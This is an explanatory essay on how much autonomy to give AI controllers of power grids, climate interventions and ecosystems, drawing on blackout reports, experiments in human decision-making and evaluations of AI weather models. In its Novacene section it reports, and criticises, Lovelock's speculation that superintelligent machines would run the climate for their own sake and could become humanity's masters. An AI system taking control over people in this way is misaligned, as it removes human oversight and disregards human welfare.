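# How much autonomy to give AI systems that manage power grids, the climate and ecosystems

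## What it means to let an AI run part of a grid, a climate intervention or an ecosystem

Electricity companies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand and find faults on their lines. Some researchers and writers want to let AI act on its own, first on power grids and perhaps one day on the climate and on ecosystems such as fisheries and forests. Their main argument is that grids, the climate and ecosystems are too complicated for people to run well. The main argument against them is that a machine's mistake could spread before anybody stopped it, and might be impossible to undo. Whoever manages a grid, a climate intervention or an ecosystem has to choose how much to let AI do, from only making suggestions, through several intermediate arrangements, to running everything.

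The choice comes up in decisions as ordinary as what to do about an overloaded power line. At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, a Swiss high-voltage line discharged into a tree and disconnected. Its electricity moved at once to neighbouring lines and overloaded one of them. An overloaded line heats up and sags, so this one could carry the excess for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators did not know about that limit, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of European grid operators. At 03:11 they phoned Rome and asked for a cut of 300 megawatts (MW) in Italian imports, which were slightly above the agreed 6,400 MW. The Italians had made the cut by 03:21, but it was too small. At 03:25 the overloaded line also discharged into a tree, probably because the heat had made it sag. Twelve seconds later Italy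 had lost its remaining links to the European network, and two and a half minutes after that the Italian grid collapsed.

Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs. According to UCTE, the right response would have been to stop the pumps nearest the Swiss lines. That required a person or a machine to know the deadline, choose this action and carry it out in time.

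Grid operators routinely work to such deadlines. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation from a body that oversees grid reliability in part of the United States, gives the example of a line that can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (a measure of electrical load) indefinitely, 900 for four hours and 950 for 15 minutes. If operators cannot carry out their plan within 15 minutes, they may have to reduce the load before anything has failed.

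### Coupled systems, controllers and closed loops

A tree in Switzerland caused a blackout across Italy. A grid is a *coupled system*, meaning that acting on one part changes others, often with a delay. Grid operators guard against failures spreading with the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any single element must not endanger the rest. UCTE found that the network satisfied the rule just before the first line tripped, but the Swiss were counting on countermeasures outside Switzerland. Living systems have longer chains of effects. In an example from an essay in the London Review of Books, fungi on tree roots influence how much carbon dioxide the trees absorb, carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the temperature helps determine which trees can grow.

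A *controller* is whatever reads a system's state and chooses the next action. It can be a person, a fixed rule or an AI. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature that the thermostat reads next, so the two form a *closed loop*, in which the controller measures the effect of each action and uses that measurement to choose the next one. Closed loops correct small errors, but they can also magnify them if the measurement comes late. When a shower is slow to warm up, for example, people can turn the tap too far because they haven't yet felt the effect of the first turn.

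Engineers write a thermostat's rule by hand, but a program trained by *reinforcement learning* develops its own by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting itself to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A grid controller in training might earn one point for every simulated five minutes without an overload and lose a thousand for a blackout. After enough attempts, it may find switching sequences that no engineer would have thought of. But it learns only from the simulator and the points, so anything missing from both has no influence on what it learns.

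### Four levels of autonomy

On the night of the Italian blackout, an AI could have had any of four roles.

- *Advice*: the AI recommends, and a person decides and acts. A screen in the Swiss control room shows that the line has 15 minutes left and that stopping the Italian pumps would relieve it.
- *Approval*: the AI prepares an action that runs only after a person accepts it. The order to stop the pumps is ready, and an operator presses the button.
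- *Bounded action*: the AI acts by itself inside fixed limits while people watch and can stop it. It may stop pumps, for instance, but may not disconnect towns. The set of states and actions within which a controller may work is its *operating envelope*.
- *Unsupervised action*: the AI acts with nobody watching in time to intervene.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines. A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels defined by the user's role, from operator down to observer. The paper's more useful point for a grid manager is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable system consult a person before each step, or let a crude one run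 alone on a narrow task. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of things a system can act on. A program whose only tool is a calculator, for example, could run unsupervised all day and do little harm. A grid manager therefore has to decide both what the AI can switch and who must approve it.

The definition of unsupervised action depends heavily on the words "in time". A *reaction window* is the time between the first sign of an error and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. In 2003 the two Swiss lines failed 24 minutes apart. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the corresponding interval was 24 seconds. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57 and the disconnection of the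 lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. (The interval would be longer if measured from the first significant voltage swings, which began at 10:30.) A person watching a screen could have done very little in those 24 seconds. An arrangement that its designers call bounded action becomes unsupervised action whenever events move too fast for the person supervising it to respond.

Grid operators have started at the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations to help them decide faster. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that GridOptions, a tool from the European operator TenneT, was among the first AI tools to reach a transmission operator's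 control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and offers several plans, with the evidence for and against each, so that operators weigh options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid operators, want evidence that the tool is reliable before anyone tries a more autonomous mode.

### Machines that already act alone

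Automatic devices have long acted on power grids without human supervision. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value for a set time. Power stations automatically raise their output when the grid's frequency falls, because a falling frequency means that demand exceeds supply. If the frequency falls too far, other devices disconnect customers. In Italy, these mechanisms temporarily halted the drop at about 49 hertz, against a normal 50, before more power stations tripped. They acted without approval from operators, who could not have given it quickly enough.

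An objection to AI autonomy therefore has to concern the kind of machine, not just the fact that it acts alone. An engineer can read the relay's rule, feed it a test current and know what it will do at every other current. A learned controller may turn thousands of measurements into an action through millions of numerical weights, so good behaviour in ten thousand tests is evidence about the next case but does not guarantee it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws the line at fixed rules with deterministic outcomes, which is close but not quite right, since a trained neural network can also return the same output for the same input every time.

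A *language-model agent*, which is further still from the relay, is a large language model that plans steps and calls tools, such as programs that calculate how power flows through a network, to reach a stated goal. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained to predict the next word has nothing in it that enforces the laws of electricity, and that it writes a wrong number as fluently as a right one. The paper therefore has the model plan and explain, leaves the arithmetic to a trusted solver, and allows a result to be reported only after it passes an explicit check against physical limits. Adding the solver cut unmet demand in a car-charging task by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with the language model alone. The paper's agent for repairing grids after a simulated failure fixed 17 of 39 cases and roughly halved the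 total number of limit violations. That would make it a helpful assistant, but 22 unrepaired cases are too many for a controller working without human supervision. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a similar system as an exploration, not as something ready for use.

Fixed rules cover only the failures their designers foresaw. The Spanish and Portuguese schemes for disconnecting customers worked as designed in 2025 but could not stop the blackout, because the problem was excessive voltage, a kind of collapse new to Europe. Spain's operators could not act in time either, because they connect by hand the shunt reactors that lower voltage. About 58% of that capacity was in service at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. This is a reason for faster automatic action, but not yet for a learned controller. The expert panel's remedies, including generators that respond to voltage and defence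 plans that cover fast voltage changes, are already technically feasible, and conventional automation can supply most of them.

### The argument for delegation

The case for letting an AI act directly on a coupled system rests on four premises:

1. People cannot model these systems well enough to run them.
2. An AI can model them better.
3. The gain comes only if the AI acts; advice is not enough.
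4. The risk of letting it act can be kept below the gain.

If all four are true, an AI should act. The first gets most of the attention but proves the least by itself, because one can accept that people can't keep up and still want them to be able to step in. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) come close to asserting the first in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory. They write that grid planners now face a mix of consumer and industrial choices too complex for humans to process, partly because data centres' demand depends on computing work rather than the weather or the time of day. They nevertheless conclude that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need manual modes and a *fallback controller*, a simpler and well-tested controller that takes over when the AI fails or leaves its envelope.

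Human failure to manage a system does not show that an AI would succeed. People struggle with some systems because there is too much data to take in, and an AI should help with those. They struggle with others because nobody has collected the data, or because the system has never been in the relevant state before, and a more capable AI would lack the same information.

The Italian blackout weakens the claim that advice is not enough, because the operators had time to act. They took ten minutes to make the call, and the cut took effect another ten minutes later. A display showing the 15-minute limit and the right countermeasure might well have saved the grid, with a person still making every decision. The last seconds in Spain are a better example of a situation where only automatic action could have been fast enough.

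The risk depends on how large the worst error could be and on its *reversibility*, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the effects. An AI that saves a little money every day but very occasionally causes a blackout may or may not be worth having. If the damage from a rare error is permanent, years of small savings may not outweigh it.

### Lovelock's Novacene

The boldest version of the argument comes from James Lovelock, the British scientist whose Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that today's AI would give rise to hyperintelligent beings that think roughly 10,000 times faster than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. In *James Lovelock*, an interview with BBC Science Focus, he said they would be well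 able to carry out projects such as building mirrors to reflect sunlight.

Lovelock relies on the machines' self-interest to keep the risk down, whereas other advocates of delegation have to show how engineers would do it. He argues in *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, that overheating is the greatest threat to life on Earth, and that even silicon-based intelligence could not cope if the planet's average temperature passed 47°C. The machines would therefore have to keep the planet cool for their own sake. Appleyard adds in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that the best way to do that is to preserve Gaia, and with it biological life, "including us".

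That last step is the weak one, because a shared interest in a cool planet does not guarantee human welfare. The current average is about 15°C, and people would suffer greatly before it reached 47°C. The machines would protect the living things that keep the climate stable, but those might be plankton and forests rather than people. Lovelock says in the interview that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, but his cyborgs would already have more than enough intelligence. The London Review of Books similarly objects that it is not at all clear that humans are necessary for regulating the climate.

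Lovelock's own model supports the same conclusion. Daisyworld, a computer simulation he built with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson, is a planet of black daisies, which absorb heat, and white ones, which reflect it. As the sun grows hotter, the white daisies spread and the temperature holds steady. The regulation works by changing how many daisies of each colour there are, so it does not protect the black daisies.

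He did not hide any of this. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, another extract, he writes that the machines will need organic life "initially at least", that they would probably see people as people see plants, and that without Gaia "they would in no time be our masters". The book is openly speculative, and its argument does not apply to the controllers engineers can build now. A program trained by reinforcement learning to balance a grid has no stake in the planet's temperature. It is trained to maximize the reward it was given, so any protection for people has to come from that reward and from the limits placed on the program.

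### How the three domains differ

The same premises can be strong in one domain and weak in another. The most discussed climate intervention is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The entries for it and for ecosystems are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Power grid | Stratospheric aerosol injection | Ecosystem |
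|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction window | Seconds to tens of minutes | Months to years | A season to decades |
| Reversibility | Supply usually returns within a day; damaged equipment takes longer | Particles settle out in a year or two, but a sudden stop lets the suppressed warming return quickly | Slow for a depleted population, impossible for an extinct species |
| Quality of measurement | Good for large equipment, poor for small rooftop solar | Good for global temperature, poor for regional effects, which ordinary weather obscures | Patchy: surveys, samples and counts |
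| Chances to learn from error | Many: frequent small faults and detailed simulators | Very few: one planet and no untreated copy | Some: many sites, but slow results and no two sites alike |

Even a total blackout is usually reversible. After the 2025 grid collapse, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The measurements are incomplete, however, and ENTSO-E's panel had to estimate how much generation Spain lost from units below one megawatt, such as household solar panels.

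The need for speed is a good reason to let an AI act automatically on a power grid, where mistakes are also frequent enough to learn from and can mostly be repaired. It is hardly a reason to let an AI control aerosol injection, because people have months to read and debate its advice before deciding how many particles to inject next year. Letting the AI act there would need a different justification, for example the political claim that governments would ignore good advice.

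A long reaction window can also be shorter than it looks, because people can't react until they notice a problem. If a fish population is counted only once a year and the counts are noisy, most of the fish may be gone by the time there is convincing evidence of a collapse.

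## Testing the claim that people cannot model or steer these systems

The case for delegation begins with the premise that people cannot model coupled systems well enough to run them. That premise mixes three claims:

- People cannot predict these systems unaided.
- Science cannot predict them even with computers.
- People cannot steer them.

The claim can mean several things, and each would justify something different. If people fail to model these systems only when unaided, a good computer forecast may be all they need. If computers fail too, an AI may have little to add. People may also be able to steer a system that nobody can predict, as a cyclist stays upright without forecasting the next gust of wind.

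### People without help

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began putting people in charge of simulated places. In one game, players had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an invented African region, and were told to improve the inhabitants' wellbeing. Terse Systems' *The Logic of Failure*, a summary of Dörner's book of the same name, describes a typical game. The players could revise their policies in six sessions over ten simulated years. They used artificial fertilizer to grow more food and expanded medical care, so there were more children and people lived longer. Everything went well for the first three sessions, but the growth was unsustainable, and famine typically broke out in the 88th month.

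The results from Lohhausen, a simulated town that 48 people each ran as mayor for ten simulated years, were more mixed. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (Why Iraq Happened, 2008), a blog post about the same book, many of them ruined the town's economy, but others did not. Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), compared the best players with the worst. The worst took up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it when they noticed another. The best were more consistent, asked fewer but more detailed questions as the game went on, and backed each main measure with several supporting ones. Intelligence, education and a scientific background did not explain the difference. Comparing extremes exaggerates the contrast, but some people evidently could run Lohhausen reasonably well.

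People also overlook unstated goals. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the Logic of Failure* (2016) gives the example of someone who tries to stop insects from eating crops and forgets about the local ecosystem, which is healthy at the time. An AI would make the same mistake if its reward didn't include the ecosystem.

Dörner's games had loosely defined goals, so it is hard to measure how far a player fell short of the best possible result. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the beer distribution game, where the shortfall is easier to measure. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews it. Deliveries take weeks. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what the public buys, which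 is four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on.

That single change caused large swings. Players ran short and ordered more, then ordered more again while the first order was still on its way. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what the public was buying. Later, the excess beer arrived and filled the stores. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had. On average, the players took account of only 34% of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although demand had been flat since week 5.

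The factor of ten is somewhat unfair to the players, because Sterman tuned the rule by simulating the game, whereas the players had one attempt. Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly with repeated practice. However, Croson and Donohue (2006) found in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory* that the swings persisted even when every player knew the distribution of demand, so uncertainty about demand does not explain them.

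People make a similar mistake about carbon dioxide (CO2). Human activity emits about 36 billion tonnes a year, and forests and oceans absorb about 18 billion, so the amount in the atmosphere will keep rising until emissions fall to the level of absorption. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology what would stabilize the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere, and 84% gave answers in which emissions stayed above absorption.

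These students may have understood baths despite their wrong answers. In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to 214 people on an online sustainability course, and only 21% chose the right graph. But when some of the participants were asked directly how emissions and absorption must relate for the amount to stabilize, 54% answered correctly, and 70% did so when the same question was about a bathtub. Most people knew the principle but did not notice that it applied to the graph. Even after they were reminded of it, only 28% chose the right graph on a second attempt.

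In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, the Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for a district in northern Norway where earlier herds had overgrazed the lichen. They had no rival herders, so greed or mistrust could not explain a bad result. All of them allowed too many reindeer. They earned an average of 342 million kroner, or 29% of the 1,184 million that the best policy would have produced, and half of them earned less than 10%. Counterintuitively, the pasture goes on shrinking after a modest cut in the herd if the remaining animals still eat more lichen than grows back.

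Players who received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level earned 509 million kroner on average, against 175 million for the rest. A description of how lichen grows, without those figures, made no significant difference.

People who knew the fishing industry did better, though their task was easier. In Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. They built 60% too much fishing capacity, but the stock ended only 15% below its best level.

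All these players worked alone or without being allowed to talk, on an unfamiliar system and without software. The experiments are therefore a fair test of unaided people but a poor guide to how a control room or a fisheries agency would perform. Modest help can improve performance. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, found that success on the CO2 task rose markedly after people discussed it for ten minutes in an online chatroom. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) reports an experiment in which expert advice counteracted people's habit of waiting to see what happens to a resource, although most of the benefit disappeared when people also received misleading advice.

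A computer could play the lichen game almost perfectly because it can be given the game's equations, but nobody knows the exact regrowth curve of a real pasture. Moxnes suspected that the figures would have helped the players less if they had known them to be highly uncertain, and the same would be true of figures given to an AI. In the field, an AI could therefore improve on people's results by at most the gap between the players and the optimum, and probably by less.

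### Limits that computers share

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that a tiny error in the starting values can ruin a forecast even when the equations are correct. To repeat part of a simplified weather simulation, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which gave one value as 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127. By his account, the difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, until in the second month they no longer resembled each other.

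The arithmetic fits his account. The original difference was 0.000127, so after 12 doublings, or 48 days, it would have grown by a factor of 2¹² (4,096) to 0.52, as large as the number itself. Entering a value a thousand times more accurate would have postponed this by only 40 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Measurements therefore have to improve exponentially to lengthen the forecast by equal steps.

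Complexity is not to blame, as Lorenz showed in 1963 with a model of a fluid heated from below. It has only three equations, which give the rates of change of three quantities:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid turns over, and *y* and *z* describe differences in temperature. The model contains no randomness, and a laptop can run it in an instant. Yet two runs that start almost identically soon reach quite different states, which would make prediction difficult even for an AI or a mind that could consider every equation at once.

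The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the 1961 simulation. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the storms. Finer and finer measurements would therefore extend forecasts by less and less, and he put the limit for even the largest weather patterns at between two and three weeks. Researchers still dispute the exact figure. AI models already forecast weather better than traditional ones by making better use of the measurements, but the growth of the remaining error still limits how far ahead they can forecast.

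Chaos rules out long-range forecasts of particular states, such as the weather in Rome on a given day in 2060, but not forecasts of averages. Anyone can predict that July in Rome will be warmer than January, and climate models estimate how averages shift as CO2 rises. Their main difficulty is a shortage of evidence. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, point out that forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, whereas climate models cover decades, and the records are too short to test them in the same way. Scientists still debate how much a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet, partly because they have no second Earth on which to run the experiment. Power grids supply abundant evidence, since operators constantly measure demand and renewable output, and a model can learn from every hour of data.

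In ecology, researchers may not even know which processes to include. Daniel Doak and colleagues asked in a 2008 paper whether major ecological surprises are inevitable. They surveyed established field ecologists, most of whom had seen at least one large change in a species' numbers caused by a process nobody had suspected. We cannot infer from one surprise in a career how often ecological predictions fail, and people remember surprises better than routine successes. But Doak and colleagues conclude convincingly that better statistics cannot easily remove this uncertainty, because the missing process is not in the data.

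On one South African island, rock lobsters eat whelks. In 1988, Amos Barkai and Christopher McQuaid reported that they had moved 1,000 lobsters to another island, where whelks were extremely numerous. The whelks swarmed over the lobsters and ate them all within a week. Any model trained on data from the first island would have predicted that the lobsters would eat the whelks. Engineers call this *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used.

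The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that the most important unknowns about the climate and technology are unknowable. That may be right, but it is hard to use as a reason to delegate decisions to an AI, because the AI couldn't calculate what is coming either.

### What the theorems about control prove

The claim that people cannot steer complex systems sometimes borrows authority from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, from 1956, sets a minimum on how many different responses a controller needs. Imagine a grid with three possible faults and three possible responses:

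| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | Stable | Overload | Low voltage |
| Fault B | Low voltage | Stable | Overload |
| Fault C | Overload | Low voltage | Stable |

An operator who has all three responses can always keep the grid stable, but an operator with only one gets a different outcome for each fault. In general, if a single response never produces the same outcome for two different faults, the number of outcomes is at least the number of faults divided by the number of responses. Someone who faces 12 faults with 3 responses will therefore get at least 4 different outcomes, however well they choose their responses.

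This constraint is real, and it applies to an AI as much as to a person. A controller that can only open or close one switch has two possible responses, no matter how many numerical weights it has. Giving the human operator more switches may help more than giving an AI control of the existing ones.

The law does not prove that natural systems have too much variety for people to handle. It applies only if one response never gives the same outcome for two faults, and engineers often design systems to break that condition. On a grid that satisfies the N-1 rule, thousands of different single failures can lead to the same acceptable outcome before anyone responds. Institutions also have more responses available than any individual because they can divide the work among many people and machines.

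In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby proved a much narrower result than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. They showed that, among controllers that make the outcome vary as little as possible, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. This does not imply that managing a forest requires a complete model of it.

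The proof works by removing unnecessary variation. If a controller sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B from the same state, it could make the outcomes less varied by always producing whichever is more common overall. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the controller can drop one. This leaves a table with one response for each state, and the "model" in the title is just that table. A thermostat's table has two rows, "too cold" and "warm enough".

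The theorem does not show that a good controller must contain a simulation or be able to forecast. It also does not establish how badly an imperfect controller will do, which is what a manager usually needs to know. An outcome that varies little is not necessarily good, so a controller that reliably kept a lake lifeless could satisfy the theorem as well as one that kept the lake full of fish.

### Steering by feedback

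People can often replace a full model with frequent measurement. In Sterman's example, a person hammering a nail looks at whether the head sticks out, hits it if it does, and looks again. This works without any theory of wood because each blow takes effect at once and the nail does not come back out by itself.

He then applies the same rule to a restaurant. A customer who orders dinner whenever he is hungry will order again each time the waiter passes until the first dinner arrives, and the table will fill with food. The rule fails because of the delay, but the customer can fix it just by remembering what he has already ordered, without a model of the kitchen.

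The ordering rule that beat Sterman's players contains exactly this repair:

orders = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × beer on order)

Here *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and *b* is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best setting for both was 1. Suppose *a* is 1 and a player is eight cases short but has already ordered eight extra. If *b* is also 1, the player orders only enough to meet expected demand. If *b* is 0.34, the average among the players, the player orders about five more cases than that, and may do so again the following week.

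The rule uses no information about the other three players or about why demand changed. Tuning it required a simulator, so its design depended on a model, but a person could follow it during the game with a pencil. The players' failure is therefore an argument for better rules and displays, but not yet for AI.

Grid operators rely on the same principle. They can't predict when each of millions of customers will switch on a kettle, but they don't need to, because power stations respond to changes in the grid's frequency, whatever the cause. Forecasts and spare capacity cover most of the remaining mismatch between supply and demand.

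Grid operators in Germany and the United States supply power very reliably. Germany's Federal Network Agency calculated that the average customer lost power for 12.8 minutes in 2023, not counting cuts of three minutes or less or those caused by exceptional events such as natural disasters. By that measure, power was available 99.998% of the time. In the United States, where the official figure includes major storms, the average customer lost power for about five and a half hours in 2022, which means power was available 99.94% of the time.

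Human institutions have steered power grids for decades, so it is hard to maintain that they cannot. They did rely on relays and automatic frequency control for much of this, within arrangements that people designed and supervised. Good average performance is also weak evidence about rare disasters such as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Feedback helps much less when the signal comes late or the damage is permanent. Moxnes's better players cut their reindeer quotas as the lichen declined, but their cuts lagged the decline by about a year and a half. No correction is possible after a species has died out. Feedback would help somewhat with aerosol injection, because its global effect would be much easier to measure than its regional ones.

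The premise holds only in a narrower form than Lovelock and other advocates of delegation need. Unaided people manage systems badly when the effects of their actions arrive late and accumulate. This is most true of ecosystems and would probably be true of climate interventions. It is least true of grids, where the need for speed is a stronger reason for automatic action. But the late and noisy signals that make ecosystems and the climate hard for people to manage also give an AI the least to learn from, which weakens the case for delegation.

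## Checking whether the AI predicts well enough to act on its predictions

Advocates of delegation also assume that an AI can model a coupled system better than people can with their existing software. Weather forecasting is the best place to test this, because AI models have been compared with very good physics-based ones for several years, and forecasters can check each prediction within days. The AI models are now usually more accurate. But a controller has to be accurate in rare and dangerous conditions too, and it has to predict the effects of its own actions, which weather forecasters never have to do.

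### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model has no such equations and is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps in the observations.

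During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the reconstruction, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeats this across about 40 years of weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the result as:

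x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here *x* is the state (temperature, wind, humidity and so on at every point of a grid), *N* is the network, and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. The computer makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps, feeding each output of the network back in as its next input. This takes minutes on a single chip, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

One run of a model gives one forecast, but users often need probabilities. Forecasters get these from an *ensemble*, a set of runs that differ slightly in starting conditions or in random noise added to the model. If 16 of 64 runs predict frost, the forecast chance of frost is 25%.

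### How well these models forecast

ECMWF has run its machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically reduces errors in forecasts several days ahead by 5–15%. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but underestimates their strength.

According to *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, from the US weather agency NOAA, the agency's AI ensemble remains skilful for about a day longer than its physics-based ensemble. A hybrid of 31 AI runs and 31 physics-based runs does better than either. Having twice as many runs helps by itself, but the result also suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors. A grid operator who can afford both therefore has little reason to use only one.

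Google DeepMind's newest model, WeatherNext 3, came out in September 2026. It reads satellite images directly and can issue a new forecast every hour. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) found in *WeatherNext 3* that its errors for the upper atmosphere were about 5% lower than those of WeatherNext 2, which gives users roughly six more hours of warning at the same accuracy. That gain came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade. In a six-week live comparison in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3's upper-atmosphere errors were about 10% lower than those of the latest AIFS ensemble in the first week of the forecast.

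Rasp and colleagues scored rain forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare to score reliably, so their scores leave out the rain that causes floods. Average scores have the same weakness because they come mostly from ordinary days, while an AI controller can do most of its damage on unusual ones.

### Weather outside the training data

A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Too few gray swans occur to test a model on, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data that excluded every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the strongest classes. They then tested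 the model on 20 real Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970 hPa.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every run of the model predicted that the storm would weaken at first and then recover slowly, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa. The model forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated an error. Its scores for ordinary global weather were as good as those of a model trained on all the data, so a manager who looked only at average performance would have had no warning.

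Removing the storms also shrank the training set, but the smaller size did not cause the failure. Sun and colleagues trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random, while keeping the strong storms, and it forecast Category 5 cyclones fairly well. They repeated each of their five training arrangements five times, so the failure was not due to one unlucky training run.

The model did better when its training data included strong storms from other regions. Versions trained without strong cyclones from one basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, could still predict some Category 5 storms there. Hassanzadeh, quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2026), said the team had reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. A learned model may therefore be able to predict an event that is new to one place if similar events have happened elsewhere.

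*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with ECMWF's physics-based model on every heat, cold and wind record set in 2018 and 2020. A record was a value beyond anything recorded at the same point on the map in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points. The AI models made larger errors on these records than the physics-based model at almost every forecast length. The further an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

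Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. A model that gives a single forecast and was trained to minimize squared error, as GraphCast was, tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 34°C and 40°C are equally likely, and the old record is 38°C. A forecast of 37°C has an expected squared error of 9, and a forecast of 40°C has one of 18. The model will therefore forecast 37°C, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking the record. Pangu-Weather was instead trained to minimize absolute error, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note. That favours the median outcome, which also falls below the record whenever the chance of breaking it is less than 50%. A physics-based run simulates one possible future, so it may well reach 40°C.

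Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles over all of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but only 9–17% were hotter than every run of WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but it also made the ensemble predict too many records.

This reply is convincing about heat, but it should not reassure a manager very much. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather stations, about half of the records were still hotter than every AI run, and 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble. These misses are partly due to comparing a thermometer at one spot with a forecast for a whole grid square. The data used to judge forecasts of extremes are also uncertain. Wessel and colleagues found that two standard reconstructions of 2022 disagreed about which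 records had occurred. One had 622,799 and the other 795,818, with only 317,268 in common, and the physics-based ensemble did better than the AI in some of the comparisons that treated the first as the truth.

The reply does not overturn the gray swan experiment either. Wessel and colleagues counted local records, and a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can learn about it from Spanish data. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in every region from the training data, so their model could not learn about them from another region. They tested only one older model, though they expect the result to apply to others that learn in the same way.

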